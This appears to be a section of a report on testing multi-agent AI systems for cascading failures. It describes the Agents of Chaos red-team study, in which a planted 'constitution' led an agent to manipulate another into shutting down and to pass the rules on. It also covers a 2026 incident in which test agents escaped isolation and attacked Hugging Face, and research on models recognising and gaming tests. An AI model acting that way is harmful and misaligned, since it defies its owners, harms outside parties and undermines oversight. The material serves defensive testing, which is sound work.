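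The procedure is somewhat circular, because the committee uses the score to decide how much testing a system needs, but the score can fall only after tests have validated the protections. A company can deal with this by scoring the system twice, first assuming that no protection is effective. In the example, this gives 9.4, which justifies a full simulation. If the controls pass, the company scores the system again, and the score may fall to 6.3. The committee should see the second score together with the simulation's results, including how many injected faults still spread and how much damage they caused.

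## Agents of Chaos and the Hugging Face incident: failures seen in live systems

The tests described so far begin with a fault or scenario that somebody has chosen. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a less structured test, in which twenty AI researchers tried for two weeks to break six agents in a live laboratory, using any method they liked.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging, tools and memory. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and unrestricted permission to run commands on that machine. It kept notes between conversations and could rewrite its own operating instructions. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used the model Kimi K2.5 and shared a server on the chat service Discord. Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another server. Each agent had an owner who controlled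 it, but other people could also send it messages.

*Agents of Chaos* describes eleven failures and five cases in which the failure the researchers expected did not occur. Many of the eleven involve one person manipulating one agent, but several of the sixteen cases concern interactions between agents.

### An exchange that lasted nine days

The longest failure was a conversation between two agents, Ash and Flux, that followed a false alarm. Their owner had shut Flux down because the agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, then learned that a user had been prompting them every few messages. This led the researchers to try to create a real loop.

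The first attempt failed. A researcher asked Ash to keep checking for changed files until nothing had changed, and Ash stopped after about three minutes. In the second attempt, the researcher asked Ash to monitor a file that every check would alter. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the set-up was complete. In the third attempt, Ash and Flux exchanged information in a shared channel. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code to compare the two. It resolved the confusion after about six minutes.

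Finally, the researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with a comment and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. It began with a question about how agents coordinate, and the two agents went on to design a coordination protocol. Flux also scheduled a recurring job, with no end date, to check for new messages from Ash.

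The cost was small, since 60,000 tokens is roughly 45,000 English words, but agents that exchanged purchase orders for nine days could do far more damage. The agents were following the researcher's instructions, so this was not an error that grew as it spread. The problem was that nothing limited the exchange, and someone other than the owner could start it at the owner's expense.

A short scripted simulation could have found the missing limit. The team would give two agents the same instruction and check whether anything stops them within, say, 50 messages. If nothing does, the system fails, even though the test can't show whether the exchange would last nine hours or nine days. The team would need a longer run to see the agents start a project of their own. That behavior matters more if the agents have tools that spend money or change records.

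### How planted rules reached a second agent

The clearest example of an unsafe practice passing between agents began when a researcher who did not own Ash suggested that they write a "constitution" for the Discord server together. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, and the researcher could still edit the document.

The researcher later added holidays with special rules. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to try to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher reminded Ash to check the constitution, Ash sent Flux a manipulative email to get it to shut down. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server, including researchers in the study.

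Ash then gave the link to Jarvis, although no person had told it to. Shapira and colleagues conclude that this extended the attacker's reach to a second agent. The case study shows that Jarvis received the rules but does not describe Jarvis following them, so it does not demonstrate a completed cascade.

Because Ash shared a link instead of a copy, a single edit could change the rules for every agent that used the link. A link also makes repair easier, as long as no agent has copied the rules into its own notes. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a correction may reach one agent while another keeps a rule derived from the old version. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a similar risk in shared memory, where corrupt entries can spread faster than checks on individual agents can contain them, because each agent trusts the shared store.

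A simulation should therefore log which agent wrote each entry, which agents read it and which acted on it. Without a record of which agents acted on an entry, a team could not distinguish what happened to Jarvis from a cascade.

The team can script this attack if its simulated agents keep their memory between sessions. In one session, an agent saves the link. The team then changes the document, starts a new session and checks whether the agent obeys the new rules and passes them on. But the team can only write this test if someone has thought of hiding instructions in the description of a holiday. In another case, an agent refused to broadcast a fake system update that contained hidden commands for other agents, and it refused again when the commands came in an image. A test suite made up of such familiar attacks might have passed an agent that would still accept an invitation to write rules.

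### Agents that confirm or correct each other

Agents can also reinforce a mistake in each other's reasoning. One researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim. But they checked it by asking Andy's Discord account, one of the accounts the email said had been taken over, and they treated their agreement with each other as further confirmation. If an impostor had controlled that account, the same check would still have reassured them.

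The two agents ran on the same model, so their agreement was weak evidence, as with the Gradient Institute's five fraud-detection agents. A scripted simulation could easily include the email, but the agents would pass a test that scored only the final answer. The team would also have to run a version in which the account really was stolen.

Contact between agents prevented harm in another case. A researcher asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When Andy later reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug warned Mira that the requests looked like manipulation, and Mira agreed to stop complying. Nobody had planned this exchange. A company that cut all contact between its agents to prevent cascades would also lose such warnings.

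With hindsight, a team could have found the failures between agents in the following ways.

| Failure | Could a short scripted simulation have found it? | What the team would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ash and Flux reply to each other without end | Yes | A check that something stops them, and a long run to see the project they began |
| Flux takes its own messages for another agent's | Yes, if it reproduced the channel faithfully | Messages labelled as they are on Discord |
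| Ash passes planted rules to Jarvis | Only after somebody had thought of the attack | An unscripted attacker, and memory that lasts between sessions |
| Doug and Mira rely on the same flawed check | Only if the test examined how they reached the answer | A second version with a stolen account |

Flux's confusion shows how simplifying a test can make its results less applicable to live systems. A developer who builds a message system in which each agent sees only messages from others removes the cause of this failure without noticing.

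### Why eleven cases give no failure rate

*Agents of Chaos* does not show how often such failures happen, and Shapira and colleagues state that they did not aim to estimate rates. One failure is enough to prove that a weakness exists, but estimating a rate requires the number of attempts, and the paper does not document every unsuccessful one. For example, several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded by opening a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempts.

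The cases also do not show which of the two models is safer, because the agents had different owners and faced different attacks. The laboratory conditions were unusual too, since people initiated most of the agents' actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the participants were trying to cause trouble. A risk team can use the study to decide what to test, but must measure failure rates on its own system.

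### When a test escapes

The laboratory was only partly isolated because the agents had working email accounts. After the two weeks, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and invented an emergency. Ash then emailed a false accusation against a named person to its full mailing list and other recipients. The consequences were mild, and researchers complained about spam.

A much larger test caused serious harm in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability when agents got out of the test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another made contact, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,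 2026). These counts are approximate because the investigators had over 70,000 messages and files to examine and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the agents' behaviour as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

The behaviour spread even though nobody had injected a fault, and more than 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message. The test did have an accidental defect, because many of the agents had received impossible tasks. But the agents spread a way of working, not a wrong value like the manufacturer's 105K. A team that traces only the faults it has planted would miss this, so it should also look for contact between agents that the design doesn't allow.

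OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 1,200 were only those that had made contact, so the figures do not mean that 58% of agents will join an attack.

The incident also shows that a large multi-agent test can cause harm if its isolation fails. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it claims in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. A test can therefore be more dangerous than the product. OpenAI also had earlier warnings, since the same report records unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage that agents caused in early July. If test agents do something that should be impossible, the company ought to stop the test until it knows why.

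Monitoring was also slow. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reports that the attack took place from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. OpenAI has since promised more isolated test environments, stricter network limits, stronger access controls and more monitoring.

Most companies are more likely to have a simpler accident. The online shop's refund test could send real money if somebody left the live payment credentials in the configuration. The team should give test agents accounts that cannot pay anyone and block outside connections with controls the agents cannot change. It should also start with a few agents and have somebody who can stop them watch the test.

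The runs also need to be isolated from one another, because runs that exchange messages are not independent, so a failure rate calculated from them would be unreliable.

### When a model recognises the test

Even a well-isolated simulation can mislead if the agents recognise it as a test and behave differently as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the user wanted a useful answer or a measurement. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

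The researchers then calculated AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model tested had the highest score, and Google's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.87. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the problem as unlikely to go away, because the ability appears to grow with model size.

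These scores measure what models can recognise when asked directly, not whether they would consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. The transcripts came mostly from chats and coding sessions, so the scores may not apply to a simulated company with several agents.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which a similar intervention had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high recognition score therefore does not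 prove that a test is invalid, but it can make evaluators cautious. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well in a simulation because somebody is testing it, or badly because its actions have no consequences. The manufacturer's procurement agent might question an order for 105,000 units because it looks like a planted error, in which case the simulation would understate the risk. The agent might instead let the order through because no real money is at stake, and the simulation would then exaggerate the risk.

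Li and colleagues want developers to report recognition scores alongside safety results. A company could measure recognition by mixing transcripts from its simulation and its pilot and asking the agents' own model to tell them apart. Both sets should come from the same model, because they found that transcripts written by Claude models looked more like real use, whichever model judged them. If the model can tell the sets apart, the team can look for clues such as invented supplier names or unusually tidy records.

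The easiest way to make a simulation look real is to connect it to real systems, but the loss of isolation makes the test dangerous. Recorded company data partly solves this problem because it can look authentic even in an isolated environment.

### The case for simulating anyway

Defenders of simulation accept that it misses failures, but argue that this is a reason to add scenarios and stages rather than omit the test. Reid and colleagues follow this reasoning when they recommend testing in stages, though their 2026 report still lists multi-agent evaluation among the gaps researchers need to fill.

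*Agents of Chaos* partly supports this reply. Once a person has discovered a failure, a team can script it and run it hundreds of times to estimate the scenario's failure rate, which two weeks of improvised attacks could not provide. The team can also test repairs, such as limiting the number of replies or preventing agents from taking rules from documents that outsiders can edit.

Shapira and colleagues argue that benchmarks and simulations include only the permissions, interactions and social context that their designers can specify and score. Adding scenarios does not remove this limit, and a longer test suite may give managers more confidence than is justified.

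A company could do more by adding a stage before release in which people spend several weeks trying to break the agents without a script. The agents would have lasting memory and the same channels they will use after release. The laboratory in *Agents of Chaos* was set up this way, and the holiday attack came to light there before any customer relied on the agents.

The case for simulation also depends on the test being safe to run. If a team is not confident it can contain its agents, it should run fewer of them with fewer permissions, even though it will learn less about how they behave at full scale.

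## Amazon's guidance: repeating the tests monthly and after every change

A test result describes a system as it was on the day of the test, and companies go on changing their agents after release. AWS deals with this in the Agentic AI Lens, its 2026 design guidance for agent systems. Two of the practices in it cover repeated testing. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* sets a calendar for fault injection, and AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* explains which failures to test and adds tests after changes. Together they give this schedule:

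- At least once a month, the team injects faults and tracks the results.
- Every quarter, the operations team holds a "game day", on which it deliberately causes failures in an environment that resembles the live one.
- Every quarter, the team reviews its scenarios and adds failures that have occurred in live use.
- On every change to an agent's behaviour, regression tests run automatically and block the release if they fail. A regression test repeats a known failure to check that it has not come back.

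The game days test the staff as well as the software. They show whether an alarm reaches anyone, whether the written instructions still work and how people respond under time pressure.

AWS also rates the risk of neglecting each practice: high for the suite of failure scenarios that runs on every change, and medium for the monthly tests. A company that can start with only one should probably choose the tests on every change.

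AWS sells some of the tools it recommends, including its Fault Injection Service and AgentCore Evaluations, which scores how agents behave. The people named in AWS's *Contributors* include AWS solutions architects and AI specialists. A team can follow most of the advice with other tools. But AWS earns more when customers test more often on its services, so its recommended frequency needs support from sources outside AWS.

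### Components, orchestration and business processes

AWS sorts failures into three classes. Failures of dependent components are the easiest to test because the team only has to simulate one broken part, such as a tool that returns an error, a database that times out, a search that finds nothing or a model that responds slowly.

Orchestration breakdowns occur between agents. Messages can get lost, arrive twice or arrive in the wrong order, and agents can deadlock, each waiting for the other. In the refund system described earlier, the checker might wait for the worker to confirm a price while the worker waits for the checker to identify the item. Each agent would pass if tested alone. To test for these failures, AWS suggests making handoffs time out, corrupting the information that one agent passes to the next, and sending several requests at once.

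In AWS's view, teams most often miss disruptions to business processes, because all the software keeps working. Suppose the shop's warehouse starts recording prices in cents instead of dollars. An item that cost $40 is now listed at 4,000 in the order database. The database responds, every message arrives intact, and the worker calculates a refund of $4,000. If the checker relies on the same record, it approves the refund. Delayed approvals and rejected outputs are also disruptions of this kind.

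The Fault Injection Service mainly covers the first class. AWS describes it as a way to slow down services, make servers fail and cut network connections. A company that used only this service for its monthly test would learn little about silent failures, which came mostly from incomplete messages in the 29,000-run study. The monthly test therefore needs scenarios from all three classes.

### What a scenario has to specify

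AWS calls for written acceptance criteria for each scenario, saying that without them the team has only "an interesting demo". The criteria state which fallback should take over, how much loss of service is acceptable and how long recovery may take.

For a 20-minute outage of the order database, the shop could specify that the worker tries twice and then passes the case to a person. It could allow customers to wait until the next day, but require that nobody receives a wrong amount and that normal service resumes within ten minutes of the database's return. A system that makes no wrong payments but leaves its queue frozen for three hours would fail this test, though it would pass one that only counted wrong payments.

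The criteria also let the team compare one month's results with the next. Without the criteria, the team might judge the same recovery time acceptable in May and slow in June.

Setting a numerical threshold is harder, because agents' results vary by chance. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* warns that a threshold can let bad releases through if it is too loose or block good work if it is too tight. It suggests basing the initial threshold on the system's current performance and tightening it as the agent builds a good record.

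The shop's 80% pass mark for each of its six faults can be too tight, because a sound system may miss it by chance. If the true figure is 85% for every fault and each is tested with 90 requests, each fault has about a 7% chance of falling below 80%. The chance that at least one of the six does so is more than a third. A team whose sound releases fail that often will soon start rerunning the suite until it passes. It should decide in advance how many repeats to allow and combine the results of all of them.

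### Where the month comes from

AWS calls monthly testing "the minimum frequency that keeps resilience regressions from accumulating between cycles", but it offers no data or calculation to support this. The claim cannot hold for every system, because regressions accumulate faster in systems that change more often. A company that edits its agents twice a year has nothing new to test in most months. AWS also encourages customers to aim for daily releases, which would mean about 30 changes between monthly tests.

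If one change in 50 makes the system less able to handle faults, a month of daily releases has a 45% chance of containing at least one such change. When the monthly test then fails, the team has to work out which of the 30 changes caused it. Testing the version from halfway through the month, then halfway through the remaining half, and so on, takes about five more runs of the suite if a single change is to blame. Testing after every change would have identified it immediately.

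A team can choose how often to test based on how much harm it is willing to accept. Suppose a harmful change is equally likely to arrive at any time between two tests, and the next test always catches it. The change then stays in place for half the interval on average. At 2,000 runs a day, that is 15 days and 30,000 runs with monthly tests, or three and a half days and 7,000 runs with weekly tests.

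Only some of those runs go wrong. If the change spoils 1% of them, the system produces 20 wrong results a day, and monthly testing allows about 300 before the team finds out. To keep the average at 100, the team can afford five days of exposure, so it has to test every ten days:

Interval in days = 2 × acceptable number of wrong results ÷ wrong results per day

For a system that handles 50 requests a day, the same limit gives an interval of 400 days, so a yearly test would be enough. The 1% is a guess in both cases. A team without better information can use the smallest failure rate it would want to know about.

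A real test can also miss the change. If the change causes 1% of runs to fail, 100 test runs have only a 63% chance of including a failure. If the test misses the change, it stays in place at least until the next test. If each test catches the change with probability *d* and the tests are *T* days apart, the average exposure is *T* × (1/*d* − 1/2) days.

| Schedule | Chance that a test catches the change | Average time in place | Live runs affected by the change |
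|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, never misses | 100% | 15 days | 30,000 |
| Monthly, 100 runs | 63% | 32 days | 65,000 |
| Monthly, 300 runs | 95% | 17 days | 33,000 |
| Every ten days, 100 runs | 63% | 11 days | 22,000 |

The last two schedules use the same number of test runs, but a team that spreads them out finds the change about six days sooner. Small tests are noisier, however. The table's figures depend on the assumption that one failed run is enough to reveal the change, but if 5% of runs failed before the change, a team would struggle to notice a rise to 6% in a sample of 100.

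The formula also assumes that each test has an independent chance of catching the problem. If no scenario in the suite exposes the problem, testing more often will not help, which is a good reason for the quarterly review.

PwC's *Validating multi-agent AI systems* (2025), an article from the accounting firm's risk modelling practice, advises companies to monitor a system at intervals that suit its complexity, risk and intended use. That is easier to defend than monthly tests for every system, but each company still has to choose a specific interval.

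### Changes that should start a new test

Companies that test after every change they make still need regular scheduled tests to catch changes they do not know about. The table lists the main triggers for testing, again using the refund system as an example. Adding agents or connections is also a trigger, even if the existing agents stay the same.

| Trigger | Example | What the team should find out |
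|---|---|---|
| Changed prompt | The planner's instructions now tell it to be brief | Whether the refund limit still reaches the worker |
| New tool | The worker can search a second order database | Which price it uses when the two disagree |
| Wider permission | The checker may approve refunds up to $500 instead of $100 | How much money a wrong approval now costs |
| New base model | All three agents move to a newer model | How the whole suite turns out |
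| Unannounced model update | The planner's messages change overnight | Whether answers to a fixed set of cases have shifted |
| Production incident | A customer receives two refunds | Whether the same failure can happen again |
| Reuse of an agent | The warranty team adopts the worker | Whether the original assumptions hold there |

Teams are most likely to skip the test after changing a prompt. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* lists this among common mistakes and explains that people consider prompt edits low-risk because the code stays the same. Reid and colleagues count an agent with a new prompt or different tools as a different agent. They add that a new model version can change the behaviour of the whole system, since ways of working that suited the old version may become less effective. The team should therefore test the other agents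 along with the one it changed. For example, a planner that now writes shorter instructions might pass all its own tests but fail to tell the worker the refund limit.

AWS's *Prompt, agent, and model lifecycle management* describes a hypothetical IT support agent. Someone editing its prompt accidentally deletes the instruction to escalate unresolved problems. A model upgrade then changes how the agent interprets "escalate". Support tickets start to disappear, and nobody notices until users complain. Running a regression test with one unsolvable ticket after each change would have exposed the problem before release.

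Companies get advance notice of some model changes, such as when Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several developers, retires an old model. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, the documentation for each model launched since 7 September 2026 states how much notice customers will get. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a post on a software blog, gives the notice period as six months for most models and 45 days for others. In 45 days, a company that tests monthly may have only one planned test left, which is too few if that test finds a problem, so it should begin testing the replacement when the notice arrives. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* reported that Nova Premier, one of Amazon's own models, was due to end on 14 September 2026 and that AWS would not move customers' applications to another model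 automatically.

Other changes come without warning. If an application accepts whichever model version is current instead of requesting an exact one, Barking Iguana warns, an agent's answers can change overnight without an error, and the company hears about it from a customer. Requesting an exact version removes most of this risk. For the rest, AWS recommends periodically running a fixed set of test cases and checking whether the answers remain consistent. If the shop runs 50 such cases every day, an update that alters the answers goes unnoticed for about half a day on average. The cases should include messages from other agents, because an agent might start to accept these messages more readily while its replies to customers stay the same.

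A monthly test can miss an outside change if the test environment is out of date. AWS advises teams to run these tests away from the live system, which is safer. But if the shop copied its order database in March and the warehouse switched to cents in April, the May test will still use dollars and pass. The team has to refresh its copy of the data before each test.

Running every test after every change would be expensive. The refund suite takes 800 runs, so with daily releases it would add 40% to the workload of a system that handles 2,000 requests a day. AWS does not specify how large the suite should be. A team could test a short set of known failures after each change and run the full suite every month, or sooner if a change involves a new model or wider permissions. To judge how sensitive the system is, Reid and colleagues suggest rewording the prompts without changing their meaning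 and checking whether the agents behave differently. If they do, even small edits warrant the full suite.

AWS also recommends sending only 5% to 10% of live requests to a new version at first. At 5%, a harmful change that takes 15 days to find affects 1,500 runs instead of 30,000. The team will find the change sooner only if something it monitors gets worse, which may not happen in a silent failure.

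### A version number for the assembled system

To test after every change, a company has to know about every change, which is difficult when different teams own the agents. The warranty team might improve the worker for its own purposes and change the refund system without realising it.

PwC proposes listing each agent in the company's register of models with its own identifier and version, and doing the same for the assembled system. The system's entry records its configuration, its dependencies and how its agents interact. Suppose version 12 of the refund system consists of planner 4, worker 7 and checker 3. When the warranty team releases worker 8, the refund system becomes version 13, and the test results for version 12 no longer cover it. PwC lets companies reuse an agent's earlier tests in a new system only after assessing the new use and the risk it adds.

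PwC notes that banks typically take one to three months to validate a risk model. A system released daily would go through 30 to 90 more versions in that time. People can take that long to review the design and the acceptance criteria, but the tests have to be automated.

Software should also calculate the version number from the prompts, tools, permissions, model names and connections, so that any edit produces a new number even if nobody reports it. The number will not change if a provider updates a model without renaming it, so the company still needs the fixed test cases.

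A system version also makes it safer to undo a change. AWS advises teams to mark a known-good configuration for each agent, to be able to restore it within five minutes and to rehearse this every quarter. The known-good version may be older than the previous one, which may have been live for only an hour. But restoring agents one at a time can produce a combination that nobody has tested. If the shop returns the checker to version 3 while the planner stays at version 5, the old checker may not be able to process the new planner's messages. Restoring version 12 of the whole system avoids this, as long as the model it ran on is still available.

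## Adding agents: how scale changes a cascade and when it calls for a new test

A company that tests after every edit to a prompt or tool may still skip the test when it only adds more of the same agents. But a system that passed with five agents can fail with fifty, even if every agent behaves exactly as before. Suppose the online shop expands its refund system tenfold:

- More agents receive each message. If all of them read one shared channel, a wrong refund limit reaches four others in the small system and 49 in the large one.
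- More agents compete for the same data. If each spends 1% of its time updating the refund budget, an agent that starts an update will find another in progress about 4% of the time with five agents and 39% with fifty. Two agents that read the same balance may then both spend it.
- Retries multiply the load. Suppose the order database can answer 300 requests a minute and each agent sends five. Fifty agents send 250, which is fine until a short outage makes them try everything three times. The database then receives 750 requests a minute and may stay overloaded after the original fault has gone. Five agents would send only 75.
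- People check a smaller share of the work. A reviewer who can check 160 actions a day covers everything that five agents do if each takes 30 actions, but only 11% of what fifty do.

### How far a faulty message spreads

The reproduction number, the average number of other agents that one faulty agent causes to fail, roughly measures the first effect. If a faulty message reaches *k* agents and each acts on it with probability *q*, this number is *kq*. Each agent that fails causes another *kq* failures on average, so the cascade adds *kq* failures, then (*kq*)², and so on. While *kq* is below 1, the total number of failed agents, including the first, averages 1 / (1 − *kq*).

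| Recipients, with *q* = 0.2 | Reproduction number | Average cascade | Chance that the cascade dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.5 agents | 100% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 agents | 100% |
| 5 | 1.0 | No upper limit | 100% |
| 6 | 1.2 | No upper limit | 63% |
| 10 | 2.0 | No upper limit | 16% |

Going from three recipients to four doubles the average cascade size. At five, every cascade still ends eventually, but a few grow so large that the average size is infinite. Even with six recipients, most cascades die out, so a team that runs the test three times has a 25% chance of seeing all three die out.

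The model assumes that agents respond independently, that a message never returns to an agent it has already reached, and that there are always more agents to reach. The last assumption fails in a small system. If five agents all write to one another, *kq* is 0.8 and the formula predicts an average cascade of five, which is the whole system. The true average is 2.3, because the fault soon has few new agents left to reach. With fifty agents all writing to one another, *kq* is 9.8 and almost every fault reaches almost every agent. A test with five agents would therefore greatly underestimate how far faults spread in the larger system.

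In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) planted a false answer in one of six agents, all copies of the model grok-4.3, and varied how many of the others received it. Over 36 tasks, an average of 0.667 agents adopted the answer directly when two received it, 1.333 when four did and 1.667 when all five did. On average, a third of recipients adopted it in each case, so the increase came entirely from the extra recipients.

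That result follows largely from the design. Each agent saw one reliability score for its own information and another for the incoming message, and in all 420 decisions the model followed whichever score was higher. Two of the six scores were low enough for an agent to adopt the false answer. The experiment confirms that *kq* describes spread under these rules, but it gives no estimate of *q* for agents doing ordinary work.

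A small test can also hide a high reproduction number. Niu and colleagues let the cascade run to its end in 12 of the tasks. With four or five recipients, the reproduction number was above 1, yet the false answer reached only a third of the other agents because the rest were not susceptible. In a fully connected system of fifty agents with the same share susceptible, it could reach about 16 others.

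The formula depends on how many agents receive each message, not on the total number of agents. If the shop's planner sends each request to one of fifty workers, a faulty instruction still has one recipient. In a related result, Niu and colleagues prove that if every sender divides a fixed amount of communication among its recipients, adding connections does not change the point at which errors begin to multiply. So a company can sometimes add agents without adding much risk of this kind, provided it does not also give every agent access to every message.

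Cutting connections also makes it harder for agents to correct one another. In an illustrative calculation by Niu and colleagues, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time on its own and takes a majority vote among itself and its neighbours. An agent needs 16 neighbours for that majority to be right 90% of the time. If agents are susceptible enough to false messages, no network can meet that target and keep the reproduction number below 1. The calculation assumes that agents make independent errors, which is unlikely when they run on the same model, so real agents may need more neighbours or never reach 90%.

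### Loops, hubs and shared models

In many systems, agents send messages back and forth, so an agent may receive the same error several times. If an agent acts on 20% of faulty messages and responds independently each time, it has a 67% chance of acting at least once on an error it receives five times. But repeated messages cause no new failures when they reach agents that have already failed. These loops can therefore make the simple formula's estimate too low or too high.

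Xie and colleagues allow for repetition in their model. In each round, an affected agent misleads each recipient with probability β, and affected agents recover at rate δ. The error grows at first if βρ > δ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the network. This is roughly the factor by which a message multiplies per round if everyone passes it on. If every agent has *k* recipients, ρ equals *k*. If affected agents also recover after one round, the condition becomes the familiar *kq* > 1.

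Agents recovered slowly in experiments by Xie and colleagues. When all the agents communicated with one another, the best fit was a spread rate of β = 0.37 and a recovery rate of δ = 0.025, so an affected agent would keep repeating the error for about 40 rounds on average. At those rates, an error would spread even through a simple ring, in which each agent writes only to the next. They also planted an error in six agent frameworks, and it reached every agent in five of them, including some with a reviewer. However, they put the error in the first agent's own instructions, which gave that agent more reason to trust it than an ordinary message.

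An average can also obscure the effect of a hub. Suppose one supervisor exchanges messages with 49 workers who never contact one another. With *q* = 0.2, a fault in the supervisor misleads about ten workers at once. Yet the average agent has only about two recipients, so the reproduction number calculated from the average is about 0.4, below 1 and apparently safe. The spectral radius accounts for the hub. If the supervisor messages every worker and they all reply, one message leads to 49 replies in two steps, which is sevenfold growth per step. The spectral radius is therefore 7, and multiplying it by *q* gives a reproduction number of 1.4.

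Xie and colleagues found the same imbalance in two frameworks with a central agent. An error planted in the central agent reached all the agents, while one planted in a worker reached 9.7% of them in one framework and 15.9% in the other. A team should therefore inject faults at the busiest agent as well as at typical ones. It should not rely on the spectral radius alone, because a single error can travel the full length of a one-way chain even though the chain's spectral radius is zero.

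Shared models make cascades rarer but larger. Suppose *q* is 0.2 because one faulty message in five misleads every agent and the other four mislead none. With three recipients, *kq* is still 0.6. But in a connected system of fifty agents, 80% of faults stop at the first agent and 20% reach all fifty, so the average cascade is 10.8 agents instead of the 2.5 expected if agents were misled independently. Repeating one fault hundreds of times would not reveal this, so the team needs to test many different faults.

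### When the load spreads instead of the error

A system can also collapse without any agent accepting a false statement. *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) models how overload spreads through networks such as the Internet and power grids. Each node has a capacity somewhat above its normal load. When a node fails, its load moves to other nodes, and any that exceed their capacity fail too. *Cascading failures in spatially-embedded random networks* (2013) defines a node's capacity as *C* = (1 + α)*L*, where *L* is its normal load and α its spare margin.

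Suppose the shop has five checkers that each handle 20 refunds an hour and can manage 24, so α is 0.2. If one stops, the other four receive 25 each and are overloaded. With fifty checkers, losing one raises the load on the others to only 20.4, and nine would have to stop at once to overload the rest. Adding identical agents that can take over one another's work therefore makes this kind of cascade less likely.

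The components that agents share are the weak point. If all fifty checkers look up orders in one database and it fails, they all stop. Motter and Lai found that when load is very uneven, disabling a single key node can bring down a large part of the network. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025), a review of such models, adds that the failure of one randomly chosen node rarely has this effect, and that overloads can appear far from the first failure. Switching off a random agent is therefore a weak test, and the team should instead disable or slow down the busiest shared component while the system is under its heaviest expected load.

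In Motter and Lai's model, a failure only shifts existing work, while agents that retry create more of it. Agents may also slow down or build up a queue instead of failing outright. The model can help the team choose where to test, but the team has to measure how its own system behaves under overload.

### What happened when researchers added agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of multi-agent system. It uses nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. The study tests 260 combinations of these, with the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget.

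| Arrangement | How the agents work | Error amplification | Tasks failed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Alone | 1.0 | 53% |
| Independent | Separately, and nobody compares their outputs | 17.2 | 63% |
| Decentralised | All discuss the task with one another | 7.8 | 52% |
| Centralised | One agent hands out the work and checks it | 4.4 | 54% |
| Hybrid | One agent is in charge, but the others also talk | 5.1 | 55% |

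Kim and colleagues use the 17.2 figure to measure the extra computation that coordination failures cause, which they estimate from records of the runs. It cannot mean 17 times as many failed tasks, since a single agent already fails more than half. They put the ratio of failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3, and the averages in the table give about 1.2 for independent agents and close to 1 for the others. Once they controlled for other features of the systems, error amplification had no significant effect on performance.

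*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) also warns against using these figures in a formula for failure rates. If any agent's error spoils the result, as in the chain of six agents, a system of *n* agents can fail at most *n* times as often as one agent. A risk team that multiplied its single-agent failure rate by 17.2 would get a meaningless number.

The main comparison included no more than four agents, so it provides little evidence about large systems. In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues tested systems with one, three, five, seven and nine agents. Systems built on Gemini 2.0 Flash improved as agents were added up to seven, then got worse with nine. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, systems whose agents discussed the task performed best with fewer than seven.

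One likely reason is communication overhead. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which turns grow faster than the number of agents, from about 7 turns for one agent to a predicted 157 for ten. If the token budget stays at their average of 4,800, ten agents would have about 31 tokens per turn, or roughly a sentence. The curve is weak evidence about any particular number of agents, because the systems it was fitted to also differed in how the agents were arranged. For fifty agents it would predict about 2,350 turns, but that is far outside anything they tested.

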